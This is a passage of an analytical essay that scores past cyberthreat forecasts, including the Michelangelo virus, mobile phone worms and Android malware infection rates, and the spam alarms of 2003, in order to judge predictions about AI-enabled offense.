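# What the Record of Overhyped Cyberthreat Forecasts Says About Predicting AI-Enabled Offense

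## What does it mean to say that a cyberthreat forecast was overhyped?

In early March 1992, newspapers and broadcasters warned that a virus called Michelangelo might wipe up to five million personal computers on March 6, the artist's birthday. The virus had spread to only a few thousand machines, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 6th*.

Computer security experts have forecast many threats, including epidemics of phone viruses, spam so heavy that people would give up email, and a "digital Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack on the networks a country depends on. Similar forecasts now concern AI-enabled offense, meaning cyberattacks in which an AI system does part or all of the attacker's work. People who doubt the new forecasts often point to the old ones. How well that comparison holds depends on how the old forecasts were wrong, which the word "overhyped" leaves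 unclear. The predicted attack may never have happened, may have come ten years late, or may have come on time and done little damage.

The following definitions are adapted from the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, and *Explore Terms* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Malware is a program that someone secretly places on a device to steal or damage data or to take control of the device. A worm is self-contained malware that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. An exploit is a technique for breaching a system's security, usually through a weakness in its software. A patch is the repair a software maker issues for such a weakness. Phishing is the use of emails or websites that falsely appear to come from a reputable business or person to obtain passwords, bank details or access. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's data, usually by encrypting it,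 until the victim pays.

### Five claims inside one alarm

An alarm usually reaches the public as a single sentence with "could" in it. That sentence runs together five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The attack is possible. Someone has made it work at least once, often in a laboratory.
2. Attackers can get the means: the skill, tools, money and access exist outside that laboratory.
3. Attackers adopt it, because they prefer it to what they already do.
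4. The attacks succeed against real targets, with whatever defenses those targets have.
5. The harm is large once one adds up all the victims.

The Michelangelo forecast was wrong only about the amount of harm, which was the part that had made it news. The virus was real, it spread on floppy disks that people passed between computers, and it destroyed data on March 6. Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* recounts that Intel accidentally shipped more than 800 infected disks to customers. But the British antivirus company where Cluley then worked probably received a few dozen reports of damage, and some of those may have been ordinary faults that owners blamed on the virus.

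Other warnings lack support earlier in the chain. In April 2023 the FBI's Denver office warned travelers about "juice jacking", in which a public USB charging port installs malware on a phone. The US communications regulator, the FCC, issued its own warning five days later. The fact-checking site Snopes pointed out that neither agency gave figures on how common the attack was. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2023), Snopes then learned that the FBI called its post a standard public notice based on the FCC's existing warning, and that an FCC official had seen no rise in complaints. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the attack is rare, since a victim might never connect a stolen password with an airport charger. Still, the agencies had offered support for the first claim but none for the third.

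Academic research can have the same gap. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, examine adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that an AI system misreads them. The 2013 paper that launched the subject had more than 18,000 citations by early 2025, and researchers had shown that such images might fool self-driving cars. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using mathematically optimized adversarial examples to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, make a similar point about Rowhammer, an intricate attack on computer memory that plays almost no part in ordinary cybercrime. The success of experienced researchers in a well-funded laboratory is a poor guide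 to what criminals will find practical or worthwhile.

So adoption needs a separate explanation. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four reasons attackers would adopt a new technique: it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets at once, requires less expertise, or gets past existing defenses more easily. A technique can be real and still go unused if it does none of these.

The later claims can be put as arithmetic. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their risk models from four factors. In simplified form:

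expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The first three claims in the chain concern how many attackers there are and how often they try. If 1,000 criminals each make 100 attempts a year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5,000, the yearly harm is $5 million. If only ten criminals do this, the harm is $50,000, even though the attack itself is unchanged and would look the same in a laboratory demonstration.

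Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate these factors for one AI-assisted attack. The experts' estimates varied much more for the quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) than for the probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the quantities have no such limit. But the difference still suggests that forecasters have the least evidence about adoption and harm.

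A chain of claims also becomes less likely with every link. Someone who thinks each of the five claims is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that the whole alarm is right at about 33 percent. This is easy to forget when each step sounds plausible. But the factors can also rise together. A tool that makes an attack easier may both bring in more attackers and improve their success rate, and then harm grows faster than any one factor.

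### Scoring an old forecast

Four things about an old forecast can be checked against events: direction, date, size and mechanism.

A forecast's direction is right if the problem appeared and grew as the forecaster expected, rather than staying flat or shrinking. This is the easiest part to get right. Computers and networks have spread so widely that it was fairly safe to predict growth in most kinds of attack, so a forecaster earns little credit for that alone.

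The date matters because a forecast without one can't be proven wrong. The Michelangelo forecast had an exact date because the virus's code contained its trigger date. Few forecasters have that kind of information. At a Silicon Valley dinner in 2015, a Hewlett-Packard executive said that "a devastating cyberattack is likely to occur in the next five years." Unlike many warnings, this one had a deadline, but it didn't say how much damage would count as devastating, so by 2020 a believer and a skeptic could both have claimed to be right.

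The Michelangelo forecast was less definite about size than the usual account suggests. Antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee had predicted between 50,000 and five million infected computers, according to a history of viruses from Stanford University (2000). The press repeated the top of that range, which is a hundred times the bottom and became the famous number. Some reports hedged it until it meant almost nothing. The Southeast Missourian's *Michelangelo virus may hit systems today*, for example, said up to five million machines could be affected if the virus had infected them. The forecast was wrong on size even when judged fairly, by its whole range, because a few thousand machines is only about a tenth of McAfee's lower bound. Alan Solomon, Cluley's employer at the time, had said beforehand that the threat was real and massively overhyped, and that forecast holds up well.

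Judging a forecast's mechanism means checking whether events took the course the forecaster described, for the reasons given. This keeps lucky hits from counting as successes, and it also matters for misses, because a forecast can fail in more than one way. It can miss a technical limit, and few of the Michelangelo reports mentioned a bug that kept the virus from triggering on many older PCs. A forecast can also defeat itself, failing because people acted on the warning. The day after the virus's March 6 trigger date, *The Washington Post* reported that specialists credited the light damage to the publicity. They had some grounds, since stores had been selling out of antivirus programs and a German university had received 28 mailbags of requests for its free removal tool. But if millions of machines had been infected, all that scanning should have turned up infections on a similar scale before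 March 6. Cluley's account has many anecdotes about the demand for scanners but no such tally. Publicity probably saved some disks, but it is hard to believe that it saved millions.

### Why a count needs a denominator

The most common measure of size in this field is the number of malware samples that security companies report having collected, and it is a bad one. A sample is one distinct malicious file. Malware writers repeatedly repackage the same program so that antivirus software will not recognize it, and each version can count as a new sample. The total can multiply while the number of victims stays flat, and some samples never reach a victim.

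The infection rate, the share of all devices in a stated population that carry malware, is more useful than the number of infected devices. Ten thousand infections would be a disaster among 100,000 phones, where one in ten is infected, but among a billion phones the rate is one in 100,000 and most owners will never encounter an infected phone. The total number of phones therefore matters a great deal in judging the phone virus alarm.

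Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, uses two imaginary places to show why raw crime counts can mislead. A town of 1,000 people has 100 violent crimes a year, and a city of 100,000 has 1,000. The city has ten times as much crime, but a resident's risk is 1 in 100 there and 1 in 10 in the town. Jardine then divided cybercrime figures for 2008 to 2014 by measures of the internet's growing size. In each of more than 30 comparisons, the raw count gave a gloomier picture than the rate. Some counts, such as the number of new software vulnerabilities, worsened while the rate improved. Others improved more slowly than the rate or worsened faster.

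The choice of denominator can mislead too. Jardine's denominators included internet users, websites, Google searches and the total volume of data traffic. Traffic grows so fast that almost any crime will appear to decline when divided by it. For phone malware, the sensible denominator is the number of phones in use. But Jardine (2018) concedes in *Mind the denominator* that normalization "cannot make bad measures good," so the number of malware samples per phone is still not an infection rate.

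Dan Geer, a security researcher, raised a deeper objection in a 2015 column for USENIX, a computing association. Geer agreed that rates are a better measure than counts, but argued that a falling rate may still be falsely reassuring. Losses from cyberattacks seem to follow a power law, with many small events and a few enormous ones, so the record can keep improving until a single day's losses outweigh all the others. Geer cites a comparison by Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, that nuclear bombs go off less often than ordinary shells but are not safer. Geer adds that each quiet year makes a catastrophe more surprising but no less likely.

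How much a decade without a catastrophe counts against a forecast depends on the probability it gave. If the yearly chance were 20 percent, ten quiet years would happen only about 11 percent of the time, so a quiet decade is decent evidence against that forecast. If the yearly chance were 1 percent, ten quiet years would happen about 90 percent of the time, so they would be almost no evidence against it. Infection rates are still a good guide to common crimes, because those crimes have thousands of victims a year.

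### How a cybercrime grows, and what stops it

Scoring shows that a forecast failed, but judging whether the next one will fail too requires knowing what hindered the attackers. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) proposes treating cybercriminals as entrepreneurs who face a start-up's problems but have no access to venture capital or the stock market, only the profits from their last crime. The announcement on the Cambridge researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper (2021), compares cybercriminals' finances to those of an ice-cream stall.

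Hughes and colleagues summarize the resulting model as six stages. The theft of bank logins by phishing serves as an illustration:

1. Preconditions are whatever must exist before anyone can start. Banks have to let customers move money online, and the customers have to be reachable by email.
2. Barriers to entry keep newcomers out. A thief needs a convincing copy of the bank's website, which takes skill to build, or a ready-made template, which takes much less.
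3. Pathways to scale lead from a few victims to many. One group can sell the templates while another sends the emails and a third rents out the servers, so that nobody has to master the whole trade.
4. Bottlenecks slow a crime that is already running. Fake sites need web addresses, for instance, and thieves need a cash-out, the step that turns stolen data into money they can spend.
5. Defenders may be absent, slow or frustrated, and the crime grows in the room they leave. A bank may spot a fake site at once and still have trouble getting a foreign hosting company to remove it.
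6. Saturation sets the final limit, when too many thieves compete for the same victims, servers or customers.

A barrier to cybercrime can look like a bottleneck, but lowering it may only let more people in. If a bottleneck remains at a later step, they may steal hardly more in total than before. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that counts phishing attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the shutdown of Freenom's program of free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. If so, a tool that writes better emails would help phishers less than a new supply of free addresses.

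A structural restraint is a lasting feature of technology, markets or law that blocks one of these stages, and so keeps an attack rare, costly or unprofitable. Michelangelo could travel only as fast as people carried floppy disks from one computer to another, which kept it from scaling quickly. The bug that spared many older PCs was luck rather than a structural restraint, since the next virus writer could have avoided it. Even a structural restraint can disappear. Once most computers were on a network, malware no longer had to wait for someone to carry a disk, so a forecaster who had concluded from 1992 that viruses spread slowly would have been wrong.

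The model applies to the timing of a threat as well as its size. Hughes and colleagues argue that criminal innovations take a long time to mature and that many experiments fail before they scale, because criminals have no investors to carry them through early losses and the police remove some of their competitors. A forecaster who expects widespread attacks within a year or two of the first working one is likely to be too early, even if such attacks do eventually become more common.

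Anderson and colleagues hope that their framework can help predict which new crimes will take off. They drew it from case studies of crimes whose outcomes they already knew, so its predictive value still needs testing. It also assumes that the attacker needs to make a living. Michelangelo's unknown author wanted no money, and a government that attacks another country's power grid does not need to make a profit. Such attackers don't face the cash-out bottleneck, so whatever holds them back must be something else, such as the technical difficulty of the attack or fear of retaliation.

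## Why did the predicted mobile malware epidemic not happen?

In June 2004 antivirus companies received a worm called Cabir, the first malicious program written specifically for smartphones. It ran on Symbian, then the most common smartphone operating system, and spread over Bluetooth. Cabir did nothing worse than drain the battery, but it was awkward to study because an infected phone began scanning for others as soon as someone turned it on. So the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure took four infected phones to the bomb shelter in its basement and posted a guard at the door, as its chief research officer, Mikko Hypponen, recounted in *Malware Goes Mobile* (2006).

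### The forecasts

Hypponen wrote that article for *Scientific American* in November 2006, when researchers knew of more than 300 malicious programs for smartphones. For phones, he wrote, "the time is now 1988", when many experts dismissed PC viruses as a novelty. Phone malware was still little more than a nuisance, but he thought it could quickly become a worse problem than PC malware unless security companies, network operators, phone designers and users all worked to contain it.

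That "unless" makes the forecast hard to score. Hypponen would be right if the industry acted and no epidemic followed, or if it did nothing and one did. He would clearly have been wrong only if the industry had done nothing and no epidemic had followed.

He also seems to have expected the industry to act. Earlier in 2006 he said in an interview for ZDNet Australia's *First mobile phone virus nears 2nd birthday* that phone viruses were unlikely to get as bad as PC viruses. Microsoft and the hardware makers had done nothing about viruses in 1988, he explained, whereas phone makers and network operators were already working on the problem. So the magazine's readers got a warning and the interview's readers got something close to reassurance, from the same expert in the same year. (F-Secure sold antivirus software for phones, so it had something to gain from the gloomier version.)

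In a 2007 talk, Hypponen gave several reasons to expect little malware on the new iPhone, including that Apple offered outside developers no tools to write programs for it and that it couldn't receive files over Bluetooth. He also gave reasons to expect an attack, which were the phone's user base, the number of eager hackers and Apple's inexperience at making phones. He put the chance of an iPhone virus at 90 percent, without saying when it would appear or how large the outbreak would be, and said it might spread by text message or email.

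An iPhone worm called Ikee appeared in November 2009. According to Cluley's *First iPhone worm discovered*, it changed a phone's wallpaper to a photo of the pop singer Rick Astley and then looked for more iPhones on the mobile network. It could infect only jailbroken phones, meaning those whose owners had removed Apple's limits on what software they could run, and only if the owner had also installed a remote login program and left the default password unchanged. Cluley knew of no confirmed cases outside Australia. A second, more malicious worm appeared two weeks later and tried to reach phones in the Netherlands as well, but F-Secure said it was not widespread, according to Darknet (2009).

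Taken literally, the 90 percent forecast came true in a little over two years. But Ikee did not spread by text message or email, and it could not infect an unmodified iPhone. Hypponen had forecast only that someone would make an attack work at least once, which is the easiest of an alarm's five claims to get right. One working worm is very weak evidence for an epidemic, and he did not predict one on his slide.

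### How far the early worms got

The first phone worms were real. F-Secure and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky each kept lists of countries with confirmed infections, and Kaspersky's *Mobile Malware Evolution* lists more than 20 for Cabir and more than 20 for a second worm, CommWarrior. Cabir's best-known local outbreak came in August 2005 at the world athletics championships in Helsinki, where tens of thousands of people sat within Bluetooth range of one another. Stadium staff put warnings on the big screen, and F-Secure helped set up a desk to disinfect phones.

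CommWarrior, which appeared in 2005, could spread farther. Besides Bluetooth, it used MMS, the multimedia messaging service people used to send pictures, and sent itself to every number in the phone's address book. In 2007 slides, Hypponen described an operator with 9 million customers where infected messages made up almost 5 percent of MMS traffic. Few people sent picture messages and an infected phone sent them constantly, so a small number of phones could account for a noticeable share of the traffic. At another operator, with 14 million customers, a little over 8,000 infected phones had sent more than 450,000 messages, or about 56 per phone. The infection rate there was about 0.06 percent.

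Kaspersky also counted infected messages at a large Russian operator for four weeks in June and July 2006. Weekly totals ranged from about 5,200 to 6,400, with no upward trend. A worm that was spreading rapidly would have multiplied over a month. But the operator was already scanning its traffic with Kaspersky's software, so filtering may partly explain the lack of growth.

Both worms needed the phone's owner to accept the file and install it, which for Cabir meant confirming three times. When Hypponen asked victims why they had agreed, many said they had first refused, but the prompt came straight back and blocked the phone until they gave in or walked out of range. None of the roughly 300 malicious programs he knew of exploited a flaw in the phone's software. A good part of the early problem was a badly designed prompt, which phone makers were fixing by 2007.

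### A threshold at 9.5 percent

The most precise forecast came from network scientists. *Understanding the Spreading Patterns of Mobile Phone Viruses* (Wang et al., 2009) simulated two kinds of virus using the anonymized billing records of 6.2 million customers of one mobile operator. The records listed who had contacted whom and which phone tower was nearest each time.

A Bluetooth virus in the simulation could infect any vulnerable phone within 10 meters. Around a single phone tower, the number of infected phones grew at the rate

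dI/dt = k × S × I / N

where I is the number of infected phones, S the number of phones that can still catch the virus, N the number of users in the area, and k the average number of users within Bluetooth range. This is a standard formula for a disease from which nobody recovers. People carried the virus to new towers as they traveled, so it reached every vulnerable phone in the end, but slowly if those phones were rare. For an operating system on 1 percent of phones this took several months. For a system on 30 percent, the virus reached 85 percent of its phones in a few hours and nearly all of them within a week.

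An MMS virus needed two minutes to send itself to everyone a phone's owner had been in touch with during a month. It finished spreading within hours, but it couldn't reach everyone, because a virus written for Symbian can pass only between Symbian phones. When few phones run Symbian, those whose owners contact one another form small, separate clusters, and a virus released in one cluster stays there. As Symbian's market share rises, the clusters join, and at a certain share one giant cluster appears. Percolation theory describes this transition.

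In Wang's data, the giant cluster appeared when an operating system's market share reached 9.5 percent. Symbian ran on 64.3 percent of smartphones, but smartphones were less than 5 percent of all phones, so Symbian's share of all phones was about 3.2 percent. The team concluded that this market fragmentation was the main reason no major outbreak had occurred, and predicted that viruses would become a serious threat once an operating system reached the threshold.

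Two operating systems soon passed the threshold. Raghuramu, Zang and Chuah, in *Uncovering the Footprints of Malicious Traffic in Cellular Data Networks*, examined a week of traffic from a large US operator in the summer of 2013. Apple's iOS ran on 41 percent of the devices and Google's Android on 20 percent, both more than twice the threshold. Yet only 0.22 percent of iOS devices and 0.39 percent of Android devices set off any security alert. The exact threshold depends on how a network's customers contact one another, and Americans may differ from the customers Wang's team studied, but that seems unlikely to explain such low alert rates on systems so far above the threshold.

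The assumption that failed was that a vulnerable phone becomes infected whenever a copy of the virus arrives. In the simplest version of percolation theory, a large outbreak is possible if each infected phone passes the virus to more than one other phone on average:

m × c × p > 1

Here m is the market share, c is the average number of further contacts a newly infected phone can send the virus to, and p is the chance that a copy sent to a vulnerable phone infects it. Wang's team in effect set p at 1, so their threshold of 9.5 percent corresponds to a c of about 10.5. If only half the copies succeed, the threshold doubles to 19 percent. If one in ten succeeds, it rises to 95 percent, and if p is much lower than that, no market share is high enough. CommWarrior got several tries at each victim, which raised p. But operators that scanned MMS traffic lowered it, and on an ordinary iPhone p was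 close to zero for this kind of virus, because the phone would not install a program that arrived as an attachment.

Some of this was clear at the time. In 2009, Techdirt's *After Five Years, Apparently The Mobile Virus Flood Is Really Coming* responded to Wang's team by pointing out that every MMS passes through the operator's servers, where the operator can scan it. Its other objection, which has held up much less well, was that phone malware probably couldn't make much money, since investigators could trace payments from premium-rate message scams.

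In November 2010, Northeastern University researchers thought that the prediction in their 2009 paper had come true. According to News@Northeastern's *Northeastern researchers made the call on "zombie virus"* (2010), a virus had hit more than a million smartphones in China since September. It sent infected text messages to each phone's contacts and ran up as much as $300,000 a day in charges. The virus ran on Symbian, which had reached 6.4 percent of the market by the team's preliminary figures. Co-author László Barabási considered that close enough to the threshold.

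A real outbreak at 6.4 percent would count against the model rather than confirm it, because the model rules out large outbreaks of this kind below the threshold. The outbreak was also smaller than it sounds, since a million phones was a fraction of 1 percent of the hundreds of millions in China. The Chinese case does support the idea that contact lists help malware spread, and it is good evidence that criminals had found a way to make money from phones.

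### Four estimates of the infection rate

By 2013 the warnings had shifted to Android. One company's press release claimed that 32.8 million Android devices had been infected in 2012, which would have been about 4.3 percent of all Android devices. *The Company You Keep* (Truong, Lagerspetz and colleagues, 2013) compared that number with its own measurements and with the only earlier independent estimate, from *The Core of the Matter* (Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues). Google also published figures, and *Mobile Malware Network View*, a 2015 talk by McNamee from the network equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent, compared them with others.

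| Source | Devices | What counted as an infection | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever and colleagues | Mobile devices on a large US network, 21 days in 2012 | Looking up an internet address that known phone malware used | 0.0009% |
| Truong and colleagues | 55,278 Android devices, March to October 2013 | Running an app that exactly matched known malware | 0.26% to 0.28% |
| Raghuramu and colleagues | Over 2 million subscribers of a large US operator, one week in 2013 | Setting off a security alert, including for adware and privacy leaks | 0.17% |
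| Google, quoted by McNamee | Android devices set to US English, 2014 | Having a "potentially harmful app" installed | About 0.4% (about 0.6% worldwide) |

The lowest and highest of these differ by a factor of more than 400, and most of the difference comes from the methods.

Lever and colleagues calculated the infection rate by dividing 3,492 infected devices by 380 million. They could not recognize a device from one day to the next, so the 380 million is the sum of 21 daily counts averaging about 18 million devices. If the same 18 million phones appeared every day and all 3,492 infections were on different phones, the rate would be about 0.02 percent, roughly 20 times the published rate. The method also missed any malware that used addresses not yet on the blacklist. The 380 million included iPhones, although all ten malware families found were for Android.

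Truong and colleagues collected data from the devices themselves, through a modified version of Carat, an app that helps people save battery power. They compared each installed app's developer certificate, name and version number with lists of known malware. This method is strict and misses new malware. On the other hand, they found that infected phones tended to have shorter battery life, so people who install a battery app might be more likely than average to have an infected phone.

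Truong and colleagues' more surprising result was how little the lists agreed. One list marked 154 devices as infected and another marked 144, but only 13 devices were on both. Some scanners count aggressive advertising software as malware and others do not. When the team loosened the rule to count any app by a developer who had ever signed malware, the infection rate on each of those lists rose to at least 30 percent. The team also had to leave out a settings component signed with Samsung's own key. Several scanners had flagged one version of it, but Samsung gave every version the same number, so that component alone would have marked 7,845 devices, or 14 percent of the sample.

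Raghuramu and colleagues used the broadest definition. An app that sent the phone's serial number or location over the network in readable form could set off an alert, and such leaks were among the most common threats they saw. Many of the iOS alerts may therefore have come from careless apps rather than malicious ones, so the paper went too far in concluding from the iOS rate of 0.22 percent that Apple's closed system was failing to keep malware out.

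None of this amounts to an epidemic. Even by Google's worldwide figure, about 1 phone in 170 had a harmful app, whereas in 2006, according to Hypponen, an unprotected PC often caught something within minutes of going online. Counts of malware samples would have suggested much faster growth than infection rates did. McNamee reported that the number of mobile malware samples grew by 161 percent in 2014, while infections grew by 25 percent. Some press reports also exaggerated the problem. When one security company said that 31.7 percent of infected devices were in China, some reports said that 31.7 percent of devices in China were infected.

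These measurements are good evidence about the forecasts of 2004 to 2010, but they are more than ten years old, so they are a poor guide to infection rates in 2026.

### What a malicious program has to get past

Securelist complained that a program installed on a Symbian phone in 2005 had complete control of the phone and could even replace parts of the system without asking. Later phones have several protections against such programs.

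The first explanation is code signing, in which the developer attaches a digital signature to a program and the phone checks it before installing or running the program. Symbian introduced Symbian Signed with version 9 of its operating system. Apple went further by issuing the certificates itself and tying each one to a registered developer. Android was looser and let developers make their own certificates, so a signature could show that two versions of an app came from the same person, but not who that person was.

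A program that does get to run is confined to a sandbox, a closed compartment with its own storage. It can't read another app's data or alter the operating system, and it needs permission to use things like the contact list. This limits what one malicious app can steal and makes it harder for a worm to spread, because a worm has to take control of other functions to send itself to other phones.

Most programs also have to come through an app store, whose operator can scan and reject them. This gatekeeping is imperfect. McNamee cited a survey of 130,000 free apps on Google Play in early 2014 that found malware of some sort in one of every 700. But as Lever and colleagues pointed out, a malware writer whose app gets listed still has to persuade people to download it, just as every other app developer does. Unlike a worm, which finds its own next victim, a malicious app in a store has to win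 over each victim separately, against thousands of competitors.

If an app store later discovers that an app is malicious, it can withdraw the app and delete it remotely from phones. Truong and colleagues found no exact matches for a well-known collection of Android malware from 2010 and 2011 on any of the devices they studied, which suggests that old malware does get cleaned up. But the cleanup can be slow. Researchers exposed a data-stealing app called FakeDoc in October 2011, but Lever and colleagues still counted more than 2,000 mobile devices contacting its server the following spring.

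The last obstacle is outside the phone, where operators can scan messages on their own servers, as the Russian operator did in 2006. They can't scan Bluetooth traffic, which passes directly between phones, or traffic on a stranger's Wi-Fi.

### Who deserves the credit

The Ikee worm comes close to being an experiment, because it infected only jailbroken iPhones, while ordinary iPhones had the same hardware and used the same networks. The operators' filters evidently did not stop it, because it connected to phones directly instead of traveling as a message. The comparison isn't perfect, since the victims had also installed a remote login program with a publicly known password. Still, it suggests that blocking unapproved software on the phone did more against worms than anything the operators did.

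For malicious apps, the natural comparison is between Android users who stay with the official store and those who install apps from elsewhere (sideloading). Lever and colleagues checked the internet addresses that apps from different stores contacted. About 10 percent of the addresses for Google Play apps had a history with more than one piece of malware, against about 23 percent for one Russian store. However, their Google Play sample was the 500 most popular free apps in each category, which are probably cleaner than the rest. The infection rate Google reported was also lower for US English devices than worldwide, and other reports found higher rates in China and Russia, where many alternative stores are based, than in the West. Countries differ in many other ways, so these regional differences are only suggestive.

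There is also some evidence against crediting the official store with the low infection rate. Of the 3,492 infected devices that Lever and colleagues counted, about 71 percent had malware from families that had been distributed through Google's own market. Most Americans got their apps there, so this doesn't mean that the store was riskier than the alternatives, but it does mean that store review alone did not keep the rate low. The second most common family, NotCompatible, came from hacked web pages rather than the store. It accounted for 22 percent of the infected devices, although researchers had publicly identified it only in May 2012, partway through the study.

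Signing and the restrictions on installing software were probably the main reasons the worm epidemic didn't happen, with message filtering as a useful stopgap in the Symbian years. Store review, remote removal and the difficulty of attracting downloads kept malicious apps fairly rare. It's hard to separate the effects of these measures further because the same companies introduced most of them at about the same time.

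The forecast was partly self-defeating, since phone makers repaired the Bluetooth prompt and operators installed filters, as Hypponen had urged. But he had also wanted phone makers to install antivirus software by default, and regulators to encourage a variety of operating systems so that no single one could dominate. Variety shrank instead. By 2013 nearly every smartphone on the US network that Raghuramu and colleagues studied ran iOS or Android. The epidemic still did not come, even though the fragmentation that Wang's team had considered the main protection was gone. Apple and Google had replaced the vulnerable system with ones that a company controlled much more closely, and Apple had commercial reasons to want that control regardless of any warnings about viruses.

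So the restraint was structural, but companies had to build it. A forecaster who assumed in 2006 that phones were too varied for malware would have been right about the outcome, but that assumption soon stopped being true.

### What came instead

Hypponen's best forecast came in 2006, when he noted that phones, unlike computers, have a built-in billing system and predicted that criminals would soon exploit it. RedBrowser, a trojan (a malicious program disguised as a useful one), was already doing so. It posed as a web browser and sent text messages to a premium-rate number in Russia at about $5 each. In May 2007 F-Secure found three more fake apps on a Symbian download site. They sent messages to an international number at about $7 each. The criminals made their money through the victim's phone bill, since the operator collected the charges and passed a share to whoever owned the number.

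Other criminals went after bank accounts. Hypponen had warned in 2007 that spyware could read one-time passwords sent by text message, and by 2015 McNamee was listing banking trojans among the standard types of Android malware. The list also included Koler, which locked the screen, claimed to have encrypted the phone and demanded a ransom.

Commercial spyware developed alongside these crimes. A Bangkok company openly sold FlexiSpy from 2006, and the program sent copies of a phone's messages and call records to whoever had installed it, often someone the owner knew. In 2014, six of the 20 most common mobile malware programs in Alcatel-Lucent's data were spyware of this general kind. Malware preinstalled on a phone bypasses the app store. It is also hard to count because scanners differ in what they treat as legitimate manufacturer software, as with the flagged Samsung component.

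None of these spreads by itself. The attacker has to put some effort into each victim, so the harm grows roughly in proportion to that effort and never explodes as Wang's team had simulated.

### Phones in 2026

The iPhone's security record has worsened. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) described a kit of 23 exploits that could take over iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. The owner only had to visit a website, so there was no prompt to refuse. Google's researchers first saw parts of the kit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using them. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used the kit against visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it stole the contents of digital wallets.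 Some comments in the criminals' code looked as if an AI model might have written them.

The security company iVerify estimated that about 42,000 devices had been compromised, according to Particle.news' *Google Details 'Coruna' iPhone Exploit Kit as Leaked State-Grade Tools Spread to Criminals*. If about a billion iPhones are in use, that is about 1 in 24,000. Coruna's spread is still serious because tools like this used to be too expensive for ordinary thieves. Google's researchers do not know how it spread but suspect an active second-hand market. Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on DarkSword, another set of iPhone exploits that several groups had adopted.

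Coruna did not need Apple's approval, a place in the App Store or the victim's consent, so most of the obstacles described above did not stop it. Patching limited it to phones with old software. The kit does not work on the latest version of iOS, and Apple fixed even the flaw used against the newest vulnerable phones in January 2024, more than a year before Google's researchers first saw the kit.

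Android is becoming more like the iPhone. Since September 30, 2026, Google has required developers to register their identity before people in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand can install their apps in the normal way. The rule covers Google Play and the app stores of Samsung, Xiaomi and other phone makers. It applies to certified devices, which ship with Google's services. These make up more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China, according to a count that The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) attributes to the independent app store F-Droid. Registration closes the gap left by self-made certificates, because a banned developer can no longer make a new certificate and start again under another name.

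Opponents see the registration requirement as the end of Android as an open system. The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers will have to pay Google a fee and hand over government identification, and argues that owners will lose the right to run any software they choose. That last point is overstated. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that people can still install unregistered apps through a deliberately slower procedure, and *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that this procedure includes a 24-hour wait. The wait should make it harder for a scammer to talk someone through an installation in a single phone call.

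The rules apply in only four countries until they take effect worldwide in January 2027, so anyone with infection data could compare those countries with their neighbors before and after September 30. That would be a better test of how well gatekeeping works than any of the comparisons from 2012 to 2014.

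## Why did spam not make email unusable?

Unlike phone worms, which stayed rare, spam (unsolicited bulk email) grew about as much as the gloomiest forecasters expected, yet people kept using email. The forecasters correctly predicted that spam would spread but overestimated the harm it would do.

### Two forecasts from one company

MIT Technology Review's *Spam Wars* (2003) reported that spam grew from about 8 percent of all email in 2000 to more than half by the middle of 2003. David Heckerman, who led a machine learning group at Microsoft Research, told the magazine that spam could conceivably reach 90 percent, and that if it did, "a lot of people will just stop using e-mail." John Mozena, who had co-founded a campaign against spam, worried more about honest companies. The United States had 24 million small businesses, and if 1 percent of them each sent the same person one message a year,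 that person would get 657 extra messages a day. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that all 240,000 companies would find the same address and that nothing would block their messages.

In June 2003, Federal Trade Commissioner Orson Swindle told Congress that spam was close to killing email, which he called the internet's "killer app". Coffee (2003), in *Future of Spam Control*, wrote that "the offense has a fundamental advantage" and advised companies to move routine business from email to web portals. Securelist's review of the year, *2003*, cited surveys in which ordinary users said they might use email less or give it up.

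The best of those surveys offered only partial support. Fallows (2003), in *Spam*, reported on the Pew Research Center's June 2003 telephone interviews with 1,380 American internet users. A quarter of email users said spam had made them use email less, and 60 percent of that group, or about 15 percent of all email users, said it had done so in a big way. Just over half trusted email less. But 59 percent called spam "annoying, but not a big problem", and 93 percent of adult internet users were still using email. These results are evidence of real damage, but users don't seem to have been starting to abandon email in large numbers.

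Seven months after Heckerman's warning appeared, Bill Gates, the chairman of his company, Microsoft, made the opposite forecast. "Two years from now, spam will be solved," he told an audience at Davos in January 2004, according to CBS News' *Gates*. He described three possible methods. A sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could handle, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that was quick for one message but impractically slow for millions. The third method, which he expected to dominate in the long run, was to let people charge strangers for sending them unwanted mail. A Microsoft spokesman quoted in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* was more cautious, saying that spam would fall to "a very manageable level" and become almost an afterthought.

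### How both forecasts missed

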